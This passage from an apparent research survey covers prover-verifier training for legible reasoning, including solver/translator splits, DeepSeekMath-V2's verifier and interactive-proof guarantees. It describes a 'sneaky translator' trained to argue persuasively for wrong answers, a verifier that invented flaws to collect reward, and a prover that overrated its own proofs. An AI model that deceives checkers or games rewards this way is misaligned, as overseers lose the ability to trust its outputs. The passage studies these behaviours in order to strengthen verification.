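A prover in this game uses the same text to work out an answer and to present it. The reasoning most likely to reach a correct answer may include false starts and repeated checks, which the verifier may score poorly. Kirchner and colleagues therefore suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could rewrite the solution for readers.

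In Kim and Lee's version, the solver is a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, trained on correctness alone and then frozen. A second model of the same type, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's solution and plays two roles. The faithful translator must rewrite the solution clearly and keep the solver's answer, right or wrong. The sneaky translator is given the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. A verifier with 1.5 billion parameters learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

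The table shows accuracy on 1,024 school maths problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver followed by faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older game | 22.3% |

Separating the translator from the solver removes the loss of accuracy because the verifier no longer affects how the solver works. The translator can change the presentation but loses reward if it changes the answer, and it kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Accuracy would therefore almost certainly have stayed the same even if the translations had been no easier to check.

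The 22.3% overstates the benefit of separation. Kim and Lee changed several details of the older game and stopped it after four rounds, when the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful one's scores. The prover in their version also had to write its final solution immediately, while the translator started from a worked solution of up to 2,048 tokens. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this difference may be another main cause of the gap. A fairer comparison would let the older prover reason privately before writing.

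It is unclear whether the translations are more legible. Kim and Lee did not run a study with people, but they give sample outputs. In one problem, a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks for the total. Before training, the faithful translator worked out 3 × 42 = 126 and then 42 + 126 = 168. After eight rounds, its solution was much shorter, but it went straight from 126 to "Answer: 168" and left out the addition. The trained sneaky translator wrote nearly the same steps and ended with "Answer: 126 books". The verifier may well be able to tell these solutions apart, but a human reader has to supply the missing addition to see which answer is right.

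The translator also has little incentive to expose the solver's errors, which affected 43% of the test problems. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation loses reward if it scores above its group's average, but loses even more if it scores below. It loses the least when it is slightly more convincing than average. And because "faithful" refers only to the final answer, the translation may give reasons unrelated to how the solver reached that answer.

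### How good the verifier has to be

A verifier that doesn't know enough about a subject can't check claims about it. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), frozen language models questioned a prover and then accepted or rejected its answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, accepted answers were hardly more likely to be right than rejected ones.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) kept improving the verifier as the prover got better. Their prover writes mathematical proofs, which have no final answer to compare with a key. Experts scored a sample of proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the verifier learned to list each proof's flaws and predict its score. At first, the verifier could earn the full reward by correctly predicting a low score and inventing flaws to justify it. So they trained another model to check whether the flaws were real. That model's average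 rating of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, and the verifier predicted scores as accurately as before.

The prover also has to assess its own proof. It earns:

R = 0.76 · (proof score) + 0.24 · (accuracy of self-assessment) · (quality of self-assessment)

A prover that writes a worthless proof can receive a reward of 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless, but it receives nothing if it rates the proof as perfect. Before this training, the prover tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws in them.

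As the proofs improved, the researchers had the verifier examine each one many times and checked every flaw it reported. The confirmed results became new training labels, which completely replaced human scoring in the last two rounds. Experts gave the finished system's proofs 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90.

The prover in this system starts each round from the verifier's weights, so the two models are the same size. Kirchner and colleagues' training failed when the models were the same size. This system may have worked because it used written criticism and repeated checking, while Kirchner's verifier gave only a single score. The goals were also different. Experts could confirm that the proofs were right, but Shao and colleagues did not test whether training made them easier for people to check.

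Roytburg and colleagues compared 12 reasoning models and found that the more accurate ones tended to produce traces that were less useful to weaker models (a correlation of −0.39). They also asked small models to judge whether traces were right. On competition maths, the more useful a model's traces were, the more often a small checker was right when it flagged one as wrong (a correlation of about 0.9). On graduate-level science, this link disappeared after they controlled for length, probably because the checkers lacked the necessary facts. Three reward models, which score outputs during training, did not give higher scores to the more useful traces, so optimising for such scores would probably not improve legibility.

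A verifier designed by hand can give real guarantees. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) has language-model agents prove claims about logical circuits to such a verifier, though most questions people ask can't be put in this form. At each step the prover sends a polynomial, and the verifier tests it at a random point. If there are p possible points, a false polynomial of degree d matches the true one at that point with probability at most d/p. Over the whole exchange, the chance of accepting a false claim is below 2⁻⁴⁹, or about one in 560 trillion.

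*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proves that a model can learn to verify ordinary step-by-step reasoning without ever accepting a faulty step. The result requires a finite set of possible steps and a source of reasoning known to be correct.

The classical guarantees do not automatically apply when the verifier is human. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that they assume a verifier that carries out every check exactly, whereas a person may get even a prescribed check wrong. An honest model may also fail to answer a fair question well, which could lead a person to reject a true claim.
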